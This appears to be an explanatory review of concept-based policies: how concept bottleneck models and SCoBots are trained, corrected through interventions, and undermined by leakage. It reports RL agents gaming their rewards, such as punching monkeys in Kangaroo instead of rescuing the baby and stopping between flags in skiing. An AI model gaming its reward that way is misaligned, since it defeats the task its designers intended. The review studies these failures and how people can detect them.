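# Concept-based policies: whether human-readable concepts support trustworthy control

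## What a concept-based policy is and what trusting it requires

A concept-based policy is a two-stage rule for choosing actions. The first stage takes an observation, such as a camera image, and assigns values to variables that people have names for, such as "door open", "opponent within range" or "cart velocity". The second stage chooses an action from those values. Most policies today are single neural networks that map pixels to actions with no human-readable step in between. Researchers built the two-stage design so that someone supervising a robot or a program could see the values from the first stage and correct any that were wrong.

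The design comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to predict clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and then to grade the arthritis from those findings alone. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used the idea in 2009, but end-to-end networks had since overtaken it on accuracy. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than a hundred papers, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Most of this work concerns classifiers. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied the design to agents. The difference matters because an agent's action largely determines what it observes next,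 whereas a classifier's output has no effect on its next input.

### Observations, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent deals with its environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is just a number. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 82% of its face value. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it so as to raise the expected return. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It finds out by trying, and the credit for a good result may belong to something it did many steps earlier.

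In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, for example, an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up or toggle a door. In *Key Corridor*, a sibling environment, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. If Door Key uses the same formula, an agent that finishes in a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91, and an agent that never gets through the door gets 0, however sensibly it otherwise behaved.

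### From image to concepts to action

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, trained concept-based policies on Door Key and four other games. They write the policy as a composition:

π(s) = f(g(s))

Here s is the situation as the agent observes it. The concept predictor g maps the image to concept values, and the decision head f maps those values to an action (strictly, to a probability for each action). In their Door Key agent, g is an image network with twelve outputs, one per concept. The head is a small network with two layers of 64 units, and the design is a concept bottleneck because the head receives only the twelve concept values.

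The twelve concepts are the agent's column and row, the direction it faces, the key's column and row, the door's column and row, whether the door is open, and four yes/no values for whether the agent can move right, down, left or up. When the key is no longer on the grid, its position is recorded as (0, 0).

Suppose the agent has the key and stands at column 2, row 3, facing right, with the closed door beside it at column 3. g turns the image into a list of concepts: agent at (2, 3), facing right, key at (0, 0), door at (3, 3), door open: no, can move right: no, and so on. From this list, f produces "toggle", which opens the door. From the next image, g produces "door open: yes" and "can move right: yes", then f produces "forward", and a person who knows the game can follow each of these steps.

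Suppose g misreads the closed door as open and the way to the right as clear. The head outputs "forward", and the agent bumps into the door and stays put. The next image is identical, so g repeats the mistake, and a policy without randomness will push against the door until time runs out. The head worked correctly, and an observer can trace the failure to one misread feature of the scene. That traceability is a large part of the design's appeal.

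Concepts can be binary, like "door open", take several values, like the agent's four possible directions, or be continuous, like the velocity of a cart. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats every concept as a yes/no question about the situation. Discrete concepts lose no information this way, because each can be split into yes/no questions such as "is the key in column 3?". Splitting Door Key's twelve concepts like this produces 46.

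The predictor usually outputs even a yes/no concept as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.07 for "door open". The designer can pass that number to the head unchanged or first round it to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls the unrounded values soft concepts and the rounded ones hard concepts. The choice matters because a decimal can carry more information than a 0 or 1.

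### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train such a model. Below, x stands for the input, c for the true concept values and y for the correct output.

- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. In use, f receives g's predictions instead, with errors of a sort it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f on what g actually outputs. The head can adapt to the predictor's habits, including its bad ones.
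- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising a weighted sum of two losses (a loss is a number that measures error):

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the model's middle units to match their labels. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network in which nothing pushes them to match. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for bird photographs, so there is no natural value.

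The important difference between the training methods is whether the task loss affects g. Under independent and sequential training, g learns only from concept labels. Under joint training, it also learns from the task loss, which pushes concept values towards whatever improves the output, whether or not that relates to the concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes independent training as keeping concepts closest to their human meaning but tending to perform worse, with sequential training as a compromise.

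Reinforcement learning has no correct output y to learn from, so a reinforcement learning loss takes the place of the task loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ_C · L_C(θ)

where θ stands for all the adjustable parameters of g and f. In the version of Zabounidis and colleagues, the reinforcement learning part raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The concept part penalises squared error for continuous concepts. For discrete ones it uses a loss designed for categories of very unequal frequency, since some concepts are rarely true.

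Training this way requires the true concept values for every situation the agent passes through. In Door Key, Ye and colleagues needed 4 million labels for the joint method, but only 300 for their own. Their method runs the current policy, requests labels for a few informative images, trains g on them, freezes g, and then trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning. It repeats these steps because a better policy reaches new situations; for example, an agent that has never found the key has never seen the door open. This is effectively sequential training in rounds. They also trained a policy directly on the simulator's true concept values, which is roughly the independent scheme's head without a predictor in front of it, and used its score (0.97 in Door Key) as the ceiling for the other methods.

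### Complete and incomplete concept sets

A strict bottleneck can only be as good as its list of concepts. Door Key's list has no entry for the position of the green square. This doesn't hurt performance as long as the square is in the same corner in every episode. If the square moved between episodes, two situations could share all twelve concept values but require different actions, and no amount of training would let the decision head tell them apart.

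Raman and colleagues turn this into a condition. If the best actions in two situations differ, the concept values must differ as well:

if π*(s) ≠ π*(s′), then g(s) ≠ g(s′)

where π* is the best possible policy. They point out that in a sequential task the usefulness of a concept depends on what can happen later. The location of the door is worth knowing only if the agent can first get the key.

For classifiers the usual definition of completeness comes from information theory. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states it as

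I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

This means that once the concept values C are known, the input X holds almost no further information about the answer Y. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the answer remains after all the concepts are known. If the moving green square is equally likely to be up or down once the agent is through the door, someone who knows every concept value still lacks exactly one bit of information about the answer, and both measures equal one.

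The two measures differ when the label is partly random. If a coin toss decides the label, uncertainty remains whatever concepts are on the list, but the first measure is zero because looking at the image would not help either. The first measure seems better for judging a concept list, since it counts only what the list left out and the input could have supplied.

One response to an incomplete list is to let something else through. Zabounidis and colleagues place a residual channel beside the concepts: a layer of k unnamed units that also feeds the decision head. They tested the idea in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The strict version, with k = 0, had concepts for range, strategy, target, orientation and position. The version with a residual channel had only the first three, and the unnamed units had to supply the rest. (They call the two versions "hard" and "soft", which invites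 confusion with rounded and unrounded concept values.)

They decorrelate the unnamed units from the named ones during training to avoid duplication. This helps, but uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. They also conjecture that a policy becomes less interpretable as k grows, because the head can rely less on the concepts.

### Overwriting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and recomputes the decision. Verghese and colleagues define it for any set S of concepts. Each concept in S takes its true value, each concept outside S keeps its predicted value, and any residual units stay unchanged. The intervention is full if S contains every concept and partial otherwise. In practice, one should expect partial interventions, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

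Koh and colleagues built bird classifiers that passed raw scores to the head instead of probabilities. A raw score has no "true" value to insert, so they set it to the 5th percentile of its training values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". They also overwrote related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set "wing is red", "wing is black" and all the others.

Door Key shows why the grouping matters. Ye and colleagues give two situations in which overwriting "door open" alone changes the agent's action. But when the agent pushes against the closed door, its predictor has got both "door open" and "can move right" wrong. If a supervisor corrects only "door open", the list describes an impossible world, with a closed door on the right and a clear way through it. Training never included such a list, so the head's output depends on how it happens to generalise.

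If the unnamed units in a residual channel also encode the state of the door, correcting the named value leaves the old reading in those units. Koh and colleagues raised this problem for any side channel that bypasses the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid it by modelling how the residual units vary with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates those units.

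An intervention that sets "door open" to yes inside the model doesn't open the door. In a policy, the overwritten value also lasts for only one step. When the next image arrives, g makes a new prediction and may well repeat the mistake, so a supervisor has to keep correcting it or find a way to make the correction last.

Interventions can be used for diagnosis as well as correction. Grupen overwrote what an agent had predicted about its teammates and observed how far the team's performance fell. A large fall indicates that the agents were coordinating, and a small one indicates that each was acting alone.

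### Readability, faithfulness and control

People often describe concept-based models as interpretable by design, but "interpretable" covers too many different properties. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separated understanding how a model works from explanations produced after the fact, and divided the first into understanding the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They also warned that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other.

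Readability, faithfulness and control are separate properties of a concept-based policy. Readability means that a concept value has a name and is usually right. Faithfulness means that the decision depends on the value in the way the name implies. Control means that changing the value changes the decision as a person would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly distinguishes concept fidelity (the accuracy of the concept predictions) from intervenability (whether the output improves as people supply true concept values).

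A Door Key agent can easily have the first property and lack the other two. If it has a residual channel, the unnamed units can pick up the state of the door from the image, and the head can learn to use those units and ignore the "door open" value. The display still reads "door open: no" whenever the door is closed, and the agent still toggles closed doors, so a supervisor sees a correct label next to a sensible action. But the label doesn't affect the action, so if the supervisor overwrites it with "yes", the agent still toggles the door.

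The problem can still occur with a strict bottleneck. In the version where the green square moves, suppose we use soft concept values and train the two parts jointly. After the agent has gone through the door, "door open" should be 1, but g could learn to output 0.92 when the square is up and 0.98 when it is down. The head could then learn to steer by the difference. Both values round to "yes", so the concept is still readable and its accuracy on a test set is perfect. Joint training rewards this because the decimals can carry the square's position, which the concept list leaves out. Researchers call such extra information leakage.

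Now suppose a supervisor confirms that the door is open and sets the value to exactly 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.98 than to 0.92, the head responds as it would to 0.98, and the agent turns down even when the square is up. The original reading was already correct, and making it slightly more accurate has made the agent's behaviour worse.

A policy can have other combinations of these properties too. The agent that pushed against the closed door was faithful, since its action followed from "door open" as the name implies, but the value was wrong. A head could also respond properly when a concept is forced to 0 or 1, yet rely on the decimals in ordinary operation. It would pass a test of control, but its display would still misstate the usual reasons for its actions.

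This is why high concept accuracy, though the easiest property to measure, is weak evidence that a policy can be trusted. Measuring accuracy takes only a set of labelled observations, whereas testing control takes experiments that overwrite concept values and record how the output changes, preferably using both true and false values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both, because a model that bypasses its bottleneck should react less to either. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation cannot establish it, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree instead of declaring a method faithful or not.

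Researchers disagree about how far named concepts deliver the second and third properties. Advocates, including Koh and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, hold that people can read, check and correct a decision made through named concepts. Critics such as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reply that training puts unintended information into the concepts, so people who rely on the names can misunderstand the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, that a good model therefore has to let some extra information through, and that the better test of a model is how it responds to correction. These views differ on four questions: how concept errors affect actions and returns, whether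 correcting a concept corrects the decision, whether people can oversee a model through its concepts, and whether named concepts can cover what a capable policy needs.

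## The case for making decisions through named concepts

Researchers usually train a neural network first and explain its decisions afterwards. People who build concepts into a model think this is the wrong order, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the general argument for their view. Rudin criticized the use of "black boxes", models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. An added explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs. It must be wrong on some inputs, because if it were always right, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

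A simple model can match another model's outputs without showing how that model works, because the two can reach the same answer from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, so a summary of how the scores vary couldn't reveal how COMPAS calculates them.

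Image models have a similar problem. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute".

Rudin instead proposes constraining the model so that a person can follow its calculation. That calculation is then the explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model reached its decision. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, most COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. People can also see what a model leaves out if they can follow its calculation. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that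 many judges don't know this.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the larger improvements came from understanding the results well enough to fix the data.

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. An image has no such columns, and a concept bottleneck is meant to create them. Rudin's argument therefore covers only the second half of a concept-based policy, which chooses an action from the concepts. The first half, the concept predictor, is still a deep network, and it gives no explanation of how it reached a value such as "door open: no". But a person can at least check that value against the image, which nobody can do with the inner units of an ordinary network.

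### Knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck could compete with a standard network that had the same architecture but learned without concept labels. One dataset had 36,369 knee x-ray examples, each with ten clinical findings and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray column below gives the root-mean-square error in grades.

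| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck performed no worse than the standard network, and the sequential version matched that network with about a quarter of the data. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. On birds, joint training was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and the other two methods made over a third more mistakes than the standard network.

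Koh and colleagues also tried adding the concepts after training, by fitting linear probes to the standard networks. These are simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal units. The probes got 9% of bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models, and they were worse on x-rays too. Even an accurate probe can only show that the network has detected a bone spur. A user can't change only that finding and see how the grade changes.

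A bottleneck lets an expert correct the findings a model predicts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the recorded true ones, in a fixed order they had chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, with no change to the model's weights. Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten findings were correct, because its head had learned from true values. The bird models also improved, but large gains required correcting several groups of attributes.

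A real expert would sometimes make mistakes, which the simulated one never did. The simulation was even more favorable for birds. Because the attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so inserting those "true" values partly gives away the species. The x-ray result is stronger evidence, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Even there, correcting its concepts made one model slightly worse. That model was trained jointly with a very low weight on concept accuracy (λ = 0.01), and its learned concepts matched their labels less well.

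Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species appeared against one kind of background in training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, against 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly. The researchers caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not give this protection.

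### Objects, relations and a readable rule

Grading an x-ray requires a list of findings, but playing a game usually requires relations between things, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore built policies with more than one bottleneck, which they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. They write the policy as

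π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

where s is the last few frames of an Atari game and each function feeds the next.

- The object extractor ω turns the frames into a list of objects. Each object has properties such as its class ("ball", "enemy paddle"), its current and previous position, its size and its colour.
- The relation extractor μ applies functions that people wrote in advance, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. It involves no learning.
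- The action selector ρ chooses the action from those relations. It starts as a small neural network that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes/no tests on the relation values.

In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right in one situation because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is greater than 15 pixels. If that were a bad move, a person could check whether the extractor had misplaced the flag or the test was wrong.

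The tree replaces the network and plays the game itself, unlike the imitations Rudin criticized, which are also simpler models fitted to a network. If the conversion loses something, the agent plays worse, but the tree is still an exact account of how the agent chooses.

### The hidden opponent in Pong

In Pong, the first player to 21 points wins. A SCoBot won by an average of 17.2 points, while a pixel-based agent trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), won by 16.4. An agent that moved at random lost by 20.7.

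Delfosse and colleagues read the SCoBot's decision tree and found that it chose moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

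To test this interpretation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the SCoBot and the pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play. Nobody had noticed the problem in the pixel-based agents, whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they should.

The fix was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent on the remaining objects. The new agent won ordinary Pong by 17.5 points, slightly more than before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

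*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later measured how common the shortcut is. The agents played a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which should make the game easier. Five of the six pixel-based agents went from winning to losing, by 13 to 18 points; PPO, for example, went from +18 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from +9 to +6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

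I think Pong is the best single example for the advocates, but it shows only that named concepts can make a shortcut visible to someone who looks. They did not prevent the shortcut, since the SCoBot learned the same one as the pixel-based agents. Once people know about it, hiding the opponent during training would presumably fix a pixel-based agent too, so the discovery matters more than the repair. The repair also required a new training run. Correcting the faulty agent's concept values would not have helped, because they were all correct already and the fault was in the rule.

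Named concepts also make it easier to write new rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the baby, and the resulting agent completed the level every time. In the skiing game, their first extra reward depended on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The researchers still had to notice this problem and add a reward for speed.

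Blüml and colleagues tested agents more broadly, on simplified or slightly altered versions of 17 Atari games. SCoBots lost about 20% of their score overall, the smallest loss of any agent tested, but they still did badly on many of the gameplay changes. Human players, tested on 15 of the games, improved on 13.

### What concepts revealed about teams

An observer can't tell from a team's score whether its members are cooperating. Grupen trained concept bottleneck policies in three multi-agent games and ran diagnostic interventions on them, inserting uninformative concept values instead of true ones.

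In a cooking game, two agents deliver tomato soup from a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. One trained pair split the work, with one agent filling the pot and the other carrying dishes, and its score collapsed when Grupen overwrote each agent's predictions about its partner. In another pair, each agent worked alone on its own side, and the same intervention made no difference. In a kitchen where a barrier forced agents to pass items across, the intervention cut every pair's score almost to zero.

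Overwriting the concepts one at a time showed that only the partner's orientation mattered, not its position or what it was carrying. Values typical of normal play had the same effect, which suggests that the head was not simply failing on values unlike those in training. When Grupen trained new agents without the orientation concept, they came to depend on whether the partner was holding soup. He concludes that such teams settle on narrow conventions, which may be why they often play badly with unfamiliar partners. But the orientation units may also have carried other information, since the agents learned their concepts and actions jointly, in which case the intervention removed more than the orientation.

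The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing. Grupen overwrote each agent's predictions about itself, and doing this to an idle agent didn't change its team's score. In a capture-the-flag game, one red agent depended on its estimates of itself, its own flag and the opposing attacker, while its teammate depended on its estimates of both flags and every other player. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and watching them play confirmed this.

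In the third game, agents gather fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Interventions lowered the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, which suggested that the two were coordinating. Grupen then used a sparse regression to find which interventions had similar effects, and found no direct link between the two agents. Agent 1 was relying on Agent 4, which cleaned the river. Agent 1 used the pollution level and the direction Agent 4 was facing to decide when to run for the fruit. When Grupen overwrote either concept, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2. Working this out from recordings might have taken hours.

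### What a bottleneck costs

The scores from Delfosse and colleagues don't support the objection that forcing every decision through a short list of concepts must make an agent worse. In the table below, "guided" means that they removed concepts they judged irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. All three kinds of agent trained on 20 million frames.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel-based PPO | Human |
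|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBot matched or beat the pixel-based agent in every game except Freeway, where it was less than a point behind. Guidance helped a great deal in Skiing and Seaquest but made the agent worse at Boxing, so people's judgement about which concepts matter isn't always right.

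However, 20 million frames is a short training run for a pixel-based agent. When Blüml and colleagues trained PPO on 200 million frames, it scored 13,525 in Kangaroo and 8,588 in Asterix, well above either SCoBot in the table. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the SCoBots' advantage probably comes partly from learning faster with ready-made objects, and would probably shrink or reverse with more training. An advocate could reply that the Kangaroo score mostly measures punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, leaving a clear path to the baby, the same PPO agent scored zero.

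Grupen's agents matched ordinary PPO when the weight on concept accuracy, λ, was 0.5 or less. Performance dropped at weights above 0.75, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest environment because the concept loss outweighed the reward. Together with the x-ray results, this is good evidence that a bottleneck need not lower performance when the list of concepts suits the task and the designer tunes the training. The bird results show that a bottleneck can also lower performance.

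### What the case assumes

The case depends on correct concept labels, which were unusually easy to get in most of these experiments. Grupen took them from the simulator. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, a nearly perfect source that a robot with a camera doesn't have. They also tested a version with a neural network head on degraded input, with 5% of objects missing and positions off by a few pixels, and its performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. Ye and colleagues have since reduced the number of labels needed for training, but someone still has to know the correct labels, both during training and when correcting the agent later.

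The concepts must also contain enough information to make the decision. Ten clinical findings nearly determine an arthritis grade because doctors define the grade partly by those findings, but few tasks have such a complete set of concepts. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of objects can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which an agent must understand to move through it.

Finally, the decision head has to use the concepts roughly as a person would. The Pong agent's head did not, which people discovered by reading its tree. The heads in Grupen's agents and in the x-ray models of Koh and colleagues are small neural networks that nobody can read that way, so a bad rule would show up only through experiments. Simplifying the head may not be an easy fix. When Koh and colleagues replaced the x-ray head with a linear one, corrections became less effective, and they could not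 explain why.

Grupen ran one direct check on this assumption in the river-cleaning game by replacing every predicted concept with its true value at every step. If the agents had been using the concepts as their names suggest, the true values should have left the score unchanged or raised it. The score fell very slightly, which Grupen takes as a sign of a small amount of leakage.

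## The case that readable concepts can misstate the decision

Critics see two main problems in concept-based models. One is leakage, which Grupen suspected in a small amount. The other is the shortcut, in which the decisions are correct but the predictor infers a concept from the wrong evidence or attaches its name to the wrong thing. The usual accuracy figures can be high in both cases.

### How a correct reading can carry extra information

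Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. If A reveals nothing about B, their mutual information is zero.

Suppose a driving policy has the concept "pedestrian ahead", and consider only situations in which there really is a pedestrian ahead. The car should brake early on a wet road and later on a dry one. Half the roads are wet, and the concept list doesn't mention the road surface. The true concept value C is "yes" every time, so it carries no information about the right action Y:

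I(C; Y) = 0 bits

Now suppose the predictor's score, Ĉ, is 0.91 on wet roads and 0.97 on dry ones. As with the Door Key agent's "door open", both scores read as "yes", but the head can use the difference. If it brakes early whenever the score is below 0.94, it will choose correctly every time, so

I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit

Parisini and colleagues define task leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). A supervisor who wanted to know why the car braked early would see "pedestrian ahead: 0.91" on a display that shows nothing about water, and would probably take the number for a degree of confidence.

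They also define leakage between concepts, where I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), meaning that the predicted concepts share more information than the true ones. For example, pedestrians and cyclists might appear independently, but the predicted pedestrian score runs slightly higher whenever there is a cyclist. This can help the model, because the head can still respond to a cyclist that the cyclist concept missed. But anyone who overwrites the pedestrian score also erases its information about the cyclist.

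Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training can encode that information in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that reaches the head, and the recommendation can change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

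### Models that should have failed

Leakage can occur even without joint training. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated it in jointly trained models, where the task loss rewards any useful information in the concepts. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, also found it under sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives a signal from the task.

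*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every remaining image. A model with only those two facts should be right about half the time, but this one was right about 69% of the time.

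Lockhart and colleagues explain the result with artificial data, in which points on a page form four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above the middle", and the label alternates from each cluster to the next one up, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. A concept predictor typically turns height into a score with an S-shaped function, and the standard one gives scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. The first two count as "no" and the last two as "yes", but all four differ, so a head can learn that 0.12 and 0.73 go with one label and 0.27 and 0.88 with the other.

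So leakage can occur without any incentive, because a soft score records how far an input is from the boundary between "no" and "yes", and inputs at different distances tend to differ in other ways too. In the table below, every model should be right about 50% of the time, because the true concepts contain no information about the label.

| Data | Soft concepts | Rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 85.6% | 49.5% |
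| Clusters where the concept is never true | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% |

Rounding as a remedy also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which the concept was ambiguous for one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label. Rounding cut accuracy on this dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. They recovered most of the loss by switching off random parts of the predictor, rounding its output, and averaging over many repetitions. This method reached 95.2% on the ambiguous data and stayed at chance on the odd-or-even task.

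Havasi and colleagues tried another repair in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), the method kept the concepts rounded, let the prediction of each concept depend on the others, and added a residual channel so that the named concepts didn't have to carry extra information.

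Makonnen and colleagues also report that Mahinpei's group found some leakage through rounded concepts, though less. Parisini and colleagues hold that "hard" models, by which they mean models that combine rounding with independent training, cannot leak. Rounding alone can leak because a rounded value can still carry information in its mistakes. If the driving policy's predictor misses pedestrians only on wet roads, a 0 reveals that the road is wet, and a head trained on those outputs can learn to brake early when it receives a 0. Independent training prevents this because the head trains on true concept values instead.

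### Predicting a concept does not confine a unit to it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem is the training objective. Standard training requires the concept to be recoverable from its unit, but it does not prevent the unit from encoding other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement perfectly.

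In statistical terms, training makes the unit a sufficient representation of its concept, whereas interpretation and correction need a minimal one. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a third term to the usual task and concept losses. If Z is the unit's value, X the input and C the true concept, the new term reduces

I(Z; X | C)

which is the information the unit still holds about the input once the concept is known. When this reaches zero, the unit contains the concept and nothing more.

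The method adds a small component that takes the true concept and outputs a target value for the unit, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Training penalises the squared distance between the unit and this target, with a weight γ that the designer chooses. In the driving example, the penalty pulls the scores for wet and dry roads towards the same +3. The method also adds random noise to the units, which should mask any small differences that remain.

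To test this, the researchers left some facts about each image off the concept list and measured how much information the units still carried about them. In Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted facts included the colours of the floor and wall. The table below shows what share of the uncertainty about the omitted facts the units removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. "Minimal" is the new method with a high γ.

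| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

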